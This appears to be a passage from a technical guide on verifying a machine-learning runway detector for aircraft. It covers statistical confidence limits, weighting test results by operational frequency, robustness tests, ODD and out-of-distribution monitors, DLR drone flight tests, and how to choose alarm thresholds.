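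Cofer therefore limits input coverage to systems with a few well-defined numerical inputs, "not images". He asks whether developers could instead measure the completeness of vision data by simulator-generated scenarios, which is close to using the ODD's parameters. Moustafa and colleagues take a similar approach for road vehicles, using requirements to find gaps in the data and synthetic images to fill them. A developer can fill the grid this way, but that doesn't establish the statistical value of the synthetic images.

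### Separate results and their confidence limits

After checking coverage, the tester should report the failure rate for each group and for each rare combination within it. For the runway detector, a failure could mean missing the runway or placing its outline too far from the true position. An image that belongs to more than one group should appear in the results for each but count only once in any total. For example, an image of a wet runway with worn markings and the sun exactly at 5° is both an edge case and a rare combination.

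A group with no failures may still have a high failure rate if there are few tests. If the true rate is $p$, the chance of passing $n$ independent tests in a row is $(1-p)^n$. Setting this to 5% gives the upper limit at 95% confidence:

$$p_{\text{max}} = 1 - 0.05^{1/n}$$

| Independent tests, no failures | Failure rate could still be as high as |
|---|---|
| 2 | 78% |
| 12 | 22% |
| 59 | 5% |
| 300 | 1% |
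| 3,000 | 0.1% |

For the combination of wet runway, low sun and worn markings, the first row matches random sampling and the last row matches low-probability sampling. Passing two tests would be weak evidence of reliability, since a detector that failed on 78% of such images would still pass both about one time in 20. Passing 3,000 would support an upper limit of 0.1% on the failure rate if the tests were independent.

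The MLEAP damage data show that this problem can occur in practice. The slides list 522 test images of dents but only three of lightning strikes. The target was 95% accuracy, yet a network that got all three right could fail on up to 63% of lightning strikes. Demonstrating a failure rate of at most 5% takes 59 images with no failures, or 93 with one. The developer should decide before testing how many failures to allow, because adding images until the result is good enough would invalidate the calculation.

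When a developer calculates limits for many groups, some will be wrong by chance. With 20 groups at 95% confidence each, an average of one limit could be too low. For 95% confidence in all 20 together, the developer can use 99.75% for each, which doubles the number of failure-free tests required.

### From group results to an operational rate

The raw average over a deliberately unbalanced test set is not the failure rate in operation. To estimate that rate, the tester weights each group's result by how often the group occurs in flight:

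$$\hat{r} = \sum_g P_g \,\frac{k_g}{n_g}$$

Here $P_g$ is the share of group $g$ in operation, $n_g$ is the number of tests and $k_g$ is the number of failures. The formula is equivalent to using the importance weights from low-probability sampling. The next table uses the earlier illustrative frequencies and invented failure counts.

| Runway, sun and markings | Share in operation | Tests | Failures | Failure rate |
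|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dry, no low sun, intact | 87.318% | 28,000 | 28 | 0.1% |
| Wet, no low sun, intact | 9.702% | 28,000 | 56 | 0.2% |
| Dry, low sun, intact | 1.782% | 12,000 | 60 | 0.5% |
| Dry, no low sun, worn | 0.882% | 7,000 | 21 | 0.3% |
| Wet, low sun, intact | 0.198% | 12,000 | 240 | 2% |
| Wet, no low sun, worn | 0.098% | 7,000 | 35 | 0.5% |
| Dry, low sun, worn | 0.018% | 3,000 | 60 | 2% |
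| Wet, low sun, worn | 0.002% | 3,000 | 1,200 | 40% |

The raw failure rate is 1,700 in 100,000, or 1.7%. The weighted rate is 0.124%, about a fourteenth of that, because most of the failures come from conditions that are rare in flight.

The weighted rate is the right estimate for ordinary operation, but the last row barely affects it. If the detector failed on every image in that group instead of 40%, the weighted rate would rise only to 0.125%. If it never failed there, the rate would fall only to 0.123%. The executive summary of EASA's MLEAP report raises a similar concern about how the remaining 5% of errors are distributed in a model with 95% accuracy. Each group therefore needs its own requirement, which the detector must meet even if its average is good.

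The unbalanced test set also makes the operational estimate less precise, because only 28% of the tests come from the ordinary conditions that make up 87% of flying. The standard error of the weighted rate is about 0.017 percentage points, compared with 0.011 for a random sample of the same size. A developer who needs a precise operational rate should add a second test set with ordinary proportions. The estimate also depends on the shares $P_g$, so the developer should repeat the calculation with their highest and lowest plausible values.

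### When 3,000 frames are not 3,000 tests

The confidence limits assume that each test is an independent sample of the conditions they describe. Frames from the same approach are not independent, because a detector that passes one will probably pass the next.

A common approximation from survey statistics shows how much this matters. If there are $n$ frames, with $m$ from each approach and a correlation of $\rho$ between results from the same approach, the effective number of tests is

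$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1+(m-1)\rho}$$

Suppose 3,000 frames come from 30 approaches of 100 frames each. If $\rho$ is 0.5, they are worth about 59 independent tests, and passing all of them supports a limit of about 5% instead of 0.1%. If all frames from an approach give the same result, there are only 30 independent tests and the limit is about 9.5%. When there are no failures, the tester cannot estimate $\rho$ from the results, so it is safer to count approaches rather than frames. Even the approaches may not be independent if they all took place at one airport on the same morning.

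Simulated frames have a different problem, which is that their results may not apply to real flights. The developer can draw 3,000 settings independently and render each one, so the limit of 0.1% may be correct for images from that simulator. But if the simulator makes glare on wet ground too weak, all 3,000 frames have the same error. Rendering another 30,000 would make the estimate of the simulated failure rate more precise but would not reduce that error.

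The tester can check the simulator by recreating real approaches and comparing the detector's results on each pair of images. The real failure rate cannot exceed the simulated failure rate plus the rate at which the detector fails on a real image but passes the simulated copy:

$$P(\text{real failure}) \le P(\text{simulated failure}) + P(\text{real failure and simulated pass})$$

This holds if the simulated settings follow the same distribution as the real approaches. Suppose the detector passes 3,000 simulated tests, and in 59 independent real approaches there is no case where only the real image fails. The two limits are then 0.1% and 5%, which add up to 5.1%, and both hold with at least 90% confidence. But if the detector also passed all 59 real images, those images alone would support a limit of 5% at 95% confidence, so the simulated frames would not strengthen the statistical claim about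 real flights.

Simulated tests are still useful because they can find failures that 59 real approaches would miss. A developer should report the simulated results separately, with the number of real approaches for each rare combination beside them. If a combination has no real approaches, the developer should state that the evidence for it comes only from simulation.

### Stability under small changes

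The stability tests follow the procedure under LM-12 and use frames from every group. Besides sensor noise, the disturbances could include slight blur and a small change in exposure. Comparing each frame with its disturbed copy shows the effect more clearly than comparing two unrelated sets of images.

The results should include both the average and the largest movement of the runway outline in each group. Adding noise to one frame 100 times gives 100 measurements of the detector's stability on that frame only, so the tester should count the original frames, not the noisy copies, when calculating confidence limits.

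Disturbances need care at the limits of the ODD because they can push an image outside it. If dirt already covers 2% of the image, which is the limit, any extra dirt makes the image an outlier. Extra haze has the same effect at the visibility limit. Such images belong with the OoD test cases, which have a different pass criterion. Sensor noise usually leaves the ODD parameters unchanged, so it can be used to test frames exactly at a limit.

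The MLEAP consortium also classifies disturbances by whether they affect individual pixels, the general appearance of the image, objects, the whole scene or the sequence of events. A detector that tolerates pixel noise may still perform badly when there is a vehicle beside the runway. Testing only noise and blur, which are easy to automate, would miss this weakness.

Formal methods can strengthen a stability test by checking every disturbance to one image up to a stated size, instead of a sample. For example, a solver might prove that the outline moves by no more than three pixels if no pixel's value changes by more than a small amount. The consortium notes that most such proofs are local, so they apply only around the images the tester chose. It rates statistical testing as suitable for exploring corner cases and formal methods as useful alongside it. It considers tests that rely on expert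 judgement, such as field trials, suitable only for very specific catastrophic scenarios.

### Robustness up to the limit

In robustness tests, the tester makes the conditions worse while staying inside the ODD. One way is to change a single parameter in small steps. The tester could render the same approach with the sun straight ahead at 20° above the horizon, then lower it one degree at a time to 5°. A gradual loss of accuracy suggests that the tests have captured the effect of glare. If accuracy drops sharply between 7° and 6°, the tester should use smaller steps there and repeat the test at other airports.

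Murschitz, Zendel and colleagues, in *An Experience Report on Requirements-Driven Model-Based Synthetic Vision Testing*, used a related approach to find the operating limits of a system that detects other aircraft in video. They defined the range of variation from real observations and the requirements, then generated synthetic test images using parameter values from that range. He and Schumann, in *Statistical Analysis and Runtime Monitoring for an AI-based Autonomous Centerline Tracking System*, studied a system more like the runway detector. It uses a camera-based network to guide an uncrewed aircraft down the centre of a runway, and they extended a statistical analysis tool to help meet EASA's objectives for that network.

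Changing one parameter at a time can miss failures that occur only when conditions combine. After testing low sun and worn markings separately, the tester should lower the sun again with a wet surface and half of the paint missing. If the detector works with the sun as low as 5° on dry, intact markings but fails below 9° in this combination, it does not meet its requirements inside the ODD, even though it passed both single-parameter tests.

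The exact limits also need their own tests. Cofer describes a formal analysis of a collision-avoidance network that turned away correctly when another aircraft was dangerously close and flying in the same direction. The analysis found that the network did not turn away from an oncoming aircraft at exactly the minimum distance. Random samples would rarely include that exact distance, and tests in the interior of the domain could all have passed.

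## Testing with outliers and detecting them in operation

The second runway detector's ODD excludes fog and requires at least 3 km of visibility, but sooner or later the detector will receive images taken in 500 m of visibility. The developer therefore has to test whether the system notices such outliers in time and responds safely. Outlining the runway correctly in fog does not count towards passing this test, because nobody has shown that the model will be right next time.

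### Two kinds of monitor

An ODD monitor checks measured parameters against the written limits, while an OoD detector scores how unlike the training data an image is. The ODD monitor's rules are simple, but every parameter needs a source of data, sometimes an indirect one. Engineers at DLR, for example, calculated a drone's height above the ground by subtracting the terrain height on a map from the altitude reported by satellite navigation. A monitor can also detect fog from the image itself. In *Domain Transfer of ODD Monitoring from Aviation to Automotive*, Jünger, Torens and colleagues (2025) took an image-based fog classifier built for drones and retrained it for cars in a simulator. Such a classifier is also a learned model, so it needs its own ODD and tests.

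A simple OoD detector measures a few properties of each image, such as brightness, saturation, entropy and the share of pixels that lie on an edge. If $z$ holds these values for a new image, and $\mu$ and $\Sigma$ are their mean and covariance in the training data, the Mahalanobis distance is

$$D(z) = \sqrt{(z-\mu)^\top \Sigma^{-1} (z-\mu)}$$

The detector raises an alarm when $D$ exceeds a threshold. Because the formula for $D$ includes the covariance, the detector can flag an image whose brightness and saturation values are each ordinary but rarely occur together.

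Many detectors presented as OoD detectors use the perception model's internal signals or confidence. *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning* puts these in a separate category, out-of-model-scope monitors, because an unusual internal signal may come from the model making a mistake on an ordinary image. It recommends judging these monitors by whether they catch wrong outputs.

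### Why the monitors disagree

An OoD detector may reject a rare valid image that the ODD monitor accepts, such as one of a wet runway with low sun and worn markings. *Neural Distribution Prior for LiDAR Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2026) shows a similar problem with laser scanners, where two existing methods label tree trunks in a forest as unknown objects.

The opposite disagreement occurs when an aircraft approaches in clear weather at a lateral angle of 4.5°. The image looks like thousands of training images, but the angle exceeds the 4° limit. Only a monitor that receives the aircraft's position can reliably reject the image.

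The runway experiment in *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning* used three monitors. The ODD monitor checked the aircraft's position and attitude, the OoD detector checked four image properties, and the third monitor checked internal signals. The test set had 2,212 simulated images of 79 runways that did not appear in training. An image counted as an error if the runway detector missed the runway, reported an extra one or placed the box too inaccurately. The percentages below were calculated from the published rates.

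| Monitor | Images rejected | Share of model errors caught | Error rate on accepted images |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 0% | 20.2% |
| ODD | 21% | 23% | 19.6% |
| OoD | 19% | 20% | 19.9% |
| Model scope | 11% | 20% | 18.1% |
| All three | 41% | 48% | 17.7% |

The monitors caught about half of the errors by rejecting 41% of the images, but rejecting as many at random would have caught about 41% of the errors. The study concludes that the monitors reduce availability too much for a safety-critical system.

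However, these figures are a little unfair to the ODD monitor, because the study counts a rejection as needless whenever the model was right, even if the aircraft was outside the permitted approach cone. In an outlier test, that rejection would be correct. The table therefore shows how well the monitors predict model errors, not how well they recognise outliers.

A second test altered the images but left the position data unchanged, so the ODD monitor could not have noticed.

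| Alteration | Model wrong | OoD detector rejects | Share of model errors caught |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heavy fog | 29% | 95% | 96% |
| Light sensor noise | 32% | Nearly all | 100% |
| Light defocus | 25% | 34% | 30% |
| Medium frosted blur | 39% | 19% | 16% |

The detector also rejected 19% of the unaltered images, so the frosted blur caused no extra alarms even though it nearly doubled the model's error rate. A developer who tested the detector only on fog and noise would have rated it excellent without finding this failure.

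### What the system does after an alarm

Kaakai and colleagues list possible responses for each category of data. The main ones are below, with examples for the runway detector.

| Response | Main use in their tables | Runway example |
|---|---|---|
| Mask or filter the input | Outliers | Withhold the image from the model when reported visibility is 500 m |
| Switch to another function | Outliers, and valid regions where the model is weak | Hand over to a radio landing aid or the pilot |
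| Replace the input | Outliers, and known inputs that the model handles badly | Use a second camera when dirt covers the first |
| Limit, mask or replace the output | Novelties, and valid inputs absent from training | Withhold an outline that jumps across the image between frames |
| Cross-check dissimilar inputs | Inliers | Compare the runway's apparent width with the distance from satellite navigation |

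Masking alone leaves a gap in the data, so the constituent should send a fault flag with the gap. The receiving system can then distinguish "no runway in view" from "camera unusable", which require different actions. Replacing an input is riskier for images than for single numbers. Repeating the last clear image would show the aircraft where it was a moment ago.

Switching to another function works only if that function is valid under the new conditions. *Context-Aware Input Selection Using Operational Design Domain*, by Torens, Schirmer and Durak, gives each sensor or model its own ODD and selects between them automatically. In its landing example, a laser altimeter works up to 30 m above the ground and a satellite-based one works from 15 m upwards. At each step, the selector computes every state the aircraft could reach next, then activates enough components to cover all of them. The same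 method can switch between a person detector trained at low altitude and one trained at high altitude.

The overlap between 15 and 30 m gives the aircraft room to switch sensors. If the two ranges only touched, a small altitude error could leave it relying on the wrong sensor. The method does not work in a state that no component covers, so the designers have to prevent that state, add a component that covers it or provide an emergency procedure.

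The rules for switching the detector back on need as much care as those for switching it off. If visibility hovers around 3 km, the detector could switch on and off every few seconds. Requiring visibility to rise to, say, 3.5 km before reactivation would prevent this, but the detector would sometimes stay off when visibility is already above 3 km.

### Why a novelty can escape every input monitor

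Since a novelty satisfies every written limit, an ODD monitor will accept it. An OoD detector can help only if the missing condition affects the model's input. In the take-off example, a flight in unusually warm air can give the model the same speed and altitude as an ordinary flight, so a detector that receives only those two values cannot tell the flights apart.

An outlier detector may not use all the information in a camera image. For example, white crosses painted on a closed runway barely change the image's overall brightness, saturation or entropy, so a detector that relies on these measures may miss them. A detector based on the model's internal signals might flag the crosses, or it might treat them as more runway markings.

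Kaakai and colleagues suggest that the system may still detect a novelty if the model's output goes outside its allowed range. This could work for a control value that is far too high, but not for the closed runway, because the model would probably outline it accurately. Only a separate source, such as an airport notice, would show that the aircraft should not land there.

### DLR's flight tests

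The most relevant test in flight comes from DLR. Torens, Jünger and colleagues (2025), in *Runtime monitoring of operational design domain to safeguard machine learning components*, used a six-rotor drone in place of an air taxi. Its downward-facing camera fed a neural network that looked for people on the landing site, represented by mannequins. The ODD for the network was narrower than the conditions planned for the aircraft:

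| Parameter | Aircraft | Network |
|---|---|---|
| Altitude | 0–100 m | 20–50 m |
| Speed | 0–15 m/s | 0–10 m/s |
| Camera angle from vertical | Up to 45° either way | Up to 10° either way |
| Area | Cochstedt airfield | Four overlapping zones on the airfield |

One monitor checked all of these parameters, and an OoD monitor measured the four image properties described above. A "safety switch" marked the network's detections as trustworthy only if both monitors' checks passed. The aircraft's operating conditions also included daylight and good weather, but no onboard monitor measured either directly.

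The team made twelve flights in October 2022, some deliberately outside the network's limits. They recorded 6,993 images and labelled a random sample of 587. Over all flights, 74% of the network's detections were correct (precision) and it found 51% of the mannequins (recall). For images inside the ODD, precision was 96% and recall was 87%.

This is good evidence that the limits on altitude, speed and angle separate easier images from harder ones. It is weaker evidence about the monitors, because the scores come from sorting the images by flight condition and do not measure how often the monitors raised correct or false alarms. Even inside the ODD, the network missed about one mannequin in eight, and an ODD monitor cannot prevent those misses.

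On the last flight, three layers of clear tape on the lens simulated a blurred camera. Altitude, speed and angle were all within limits, so the images would have passed the parameter checks. Brightness, saturation and entropy were also close to normal, but the edge measure was at most 0.01 with the tape and at least 0.1 without it. Any threshold between those values would have separated the images perfectly, though lighter blur would be harder to detect.

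Most of the flights outside the ODD were well outside it. The team flew at 80 m, above the 50 m limit, and tilted the camera by 45°, beyond the 10° limit. When they flew at 15 m, fairly close to the lower limit of 20 m, they also flew too fast. The tests therefore provide little evidence about flights just outside the ODD. They were also limited to one airfield and mostly uniform ground.

The monitoring was not connected to the autopilot. In the intended design, a warning light and a count of recently rejected images help the pilot decide whether to abort, and the pilot can always see the camera image. Torens and colleagues also left out the independent hardware that certification might require, so a fault in the onboard computer could have disabled both the network and its monitors.

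### Miss rates on public benchmarks

Benchmark results for unknown objects are still far from what a landing system would need. *Box-conditional Hypothesis Testing for Out-of-Distribution Object Detection* (2026) tests detections from two networks, one trained on everyday photographs and the other on road scenes. The threshold was set to accept 95% of detections in images of known objects, which gives a false-alarm rate of about 5%. At that threshold, the miss rate, meaning the share of detections in images of unknown objects that the method accepted, was 41.1% in one setting and 22.0% in the other.

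The false alarm rate also varied between groups of detections, which the method sorts by box size and the box's relation to the image border. At a nominal level of 5%, the group rates ranged from 0.8% to 7.4% in one setting and from 2.6% to 5.3% in the other. An overall rate can therefore hide a higher rate in some groups, such as distant runways.

Other benchmarks use the name FPR95 for a different quantity. *Uncertainty-Aware Likelihood Ratio Estimation for Pixel-Wise Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025) uses road-scene test sets such as Lost and Found and Fishyscapes, where the threshold is set to catch 95% of the unknown pixels and FPR95 is the share of known pixels wrongly flagged as unknown. These figures are not comparable with the miss rates above because they measure the opposite error.

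*FindMeIfYouCan* (Montoya, Gomez-Villa and colleagues, 2025) documents a more serious flaw in the object-detection benchmark. A detector that scores boxes can raise an alarm only if the perception model draws a box. For one combination of model and test set, the model drew none in 59% of the images with unknown objects, and the usual scores excluded all those images. The score is therefore affected when a road model mistakes a camel for a car, but not when it overlooks the camel completely. Some images in the supposedly unknown set also contained people and dining tables, which the models had learned to detect.

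Montoya and colleagues removed these overlaps and divided the unknown objects by how closely they resemble the known ones. Models were more likely to miss the dissimilar objects and more likely to mistake the similar ones for known classes. The runway detector's test set therefore needs both similar objects, such as taxiways, and dissimilar ones, such as vehicles on the runway.

### Choosing the threshold

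Even a detector with much better error rates can produce mostly false alarms if outliers are rare. Suppose that 1 frame in 1,000 is an outlier, and the detector catches 95% of outliers but also flags 1% of valid frames. The share of alarms that are true is

$$\frac{0.001 \times 0.95}{0.001 \times 0.95 + 0.999 \times 0.01} \approx 0.087$$

or about 9%. Moving the threshold changes both error rates. The other two settings in the table are also invented.

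| Outliers caught | Valid frames flagged | True alarms per million frames | False alarms | Missed outliers | Share of alarms that are true |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 0.1% | 800 | 999 | 200 | 44% |
| 95% | 1% | 950 | 9,990 | 50 | 9% |
| 99% | 5% | 990 | 49,950 | 10 | 2% |

Going from the first setting to the second catches 150 more outliers and adds 8,991 false alarms, or about 60 per extra outlier. Going from the second to the third adds about 1,000 false alarms per extra outlier, so it is worthwhile only if missing an outlier is at least 1,000 times as harmful as a false alarm. That could be true if a false alarm only dims a symbol on the display. It is much less likely if every alarm makes the pilot abandon the landing, because aborted landings carry their own risks.

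A 1% false-alarm rate means an average of 12 false alarms over the 1,200 frames of a two-minute approach. The system could wait for five alarms in a row before responding. If false alarms were independent from frame to frame, this would almost eliminate responses to them, but it would delay responses to real outliers by about half a second, in which an aircraft at 70 m/s travels 35 m.

But the alarms that matter most are not independent. A detector that flags glare on a wet runway in one frame will also flag it in the next fifty. At the frequencies given earlier, 2% of frames have a low sun ahead, so a detector that rejects half of those frames and no others also has a false-alarm rate of 1%. Waiting for five alarms would not help, and crews would lose the function on many approaches within the ODD. The developer should set a maximum false-alarm rate for each edge-case condition and count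 affected approaches as well as frames.

### Building the outlier test set

Outliers are difficult to detect when they lie just beyond a limit of the ODD. Almost any detector would score well on a test set of dense fog and upside-down images, which are far outside the ODD. To test each limit, the developer can render pairs of images that differ in only one parameter, with one image just inside the ODD and the other just outside.

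| Group | Example for the second runway detector | Expected response |
|---|---|---|
| Near miss of one limit | Visibility of 2.9 km, or a lateral angle of 4.2° | Alarm |
| Paired valid image | Visibility of 3.0 km, or a lateral angle of 4.0° | No alarm |
| Broken dependency | 4.2 km from the runway in visibility of 4 km | Alarm |
| Far outlier | Visibility of 500 m | Alarm |
| Sensor fault | Dirt over 10% of the image | Alarm and a camera fault flag |
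| Similar object | A taxiway where the runway should be | No runway position from the taxiway |
| Suspected novelty | Painted crosses on a closed runway | Alarm from a separate source, once the developer has added the parameter |
| Unfamiliar valid scene | Low sun, wet surface and worn markings | No alarm |

Measurement error limits how well the ODD monitor can detect near misses. Suppose its visibility readings have normally distributed errors with a standard deviation of 0.1 km. At a true visibility of 2.9 km, it will read 3.0 km or more about 16% of the time and wrongly accept the image. Raising the alarm limit to 3.1 km reduces this to about 2%, but the monitor then rejects about 84% of valid images at exactly 3.0 km. The wider ODD for the model suggested earlier, down to 2.5 km, is a better solution, because the model is then required to handle images at 2.9 km that the monitor wrongly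 accepts.

*Assurance Strategies for Safe AI Operation* (Torens and Gupta, 2025) describes a framework under development that could supply many of these images. It generates simulated scenes inside and on the edges of an ODD, with rain, snow, fog and changing daylight, and builds the monitor from the same formal ODD. This avoids discrepancies between the tests and the monitor. However, a parameter missing from the ODD will be missing from both, so some test images should come from people who have not worked from that ODD.

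The developer can train the OoD detector on outliers even if the perception model's training data excludes them. *Uncertainty-Aware Likelihood Ratio Estimation for Pixel-Wise Out-of-Distribution Detection* uses street scenes with objects pasted in from everyday photographs. The final test should then contain other kinds of outlier, because a detector can learn to spot the pasting. Similarly, if the developer tuned the threshold on dirt and fog, the test should also include smoke or a cracked lens.

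The tests need sequences as well as single images. For example, an approach could begin in 5 km of visibility and enter haze that reduces visibility to 2 km. The tester would record when the ODD was first violated, when the alarm came and when the fallback took over. An alarm that comes after the aircraft has followed a wrong outline for ten seconds is a failure, even if the frame-by-frame score is excellent. As with the tests inside the ODD, the tester should count independent approaches and report each group separately.

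### Reviewing recorded alarms

In service, the system should record the images before and after each alarm, the measured parameters, the detector's score and the versions of the model, detector and ODD. A reviewer can then decide whether the alarm came from a true outlier, a rare valid scene, a faulty sensor or a possible novelty. With the 95% and 1% rates above, about 91 of every 100 alarms will be false. The images from false alarms are still worth keeping because many may show rare valid conditions for which the developer lacks training and test images. Recurring outliers may also justify reviewing the ODD.

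Part of this work can be automated. *From Operational Design Domain to Runtime Monitoring of AI-Based Aviation Systems* converts an ODD model into rules that check recorded log files for violations. The goal is to use the same rules in flight later. Before installing a change to the ODD, a developer could run it over a year of logs to see how many more alarms it would have caused.

Missed outliers are much harder to find because they leave no alarm. In the example, a million frames contain 50 of them among about 989,000 unflagged frames, so a reviewer who checked unflagged frames at random would find about one in every 20,000. The reviewer will find more misses per hour by starting with frames whose scores were just below the threshold, frames next to an alarm, and approaches where the pilot took over or a weather report contradicted the onboard measurement. This search cannot give an unbiased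 miss rate, so the developer still needs the outlier test set or a random sample large enough to contain some misses.
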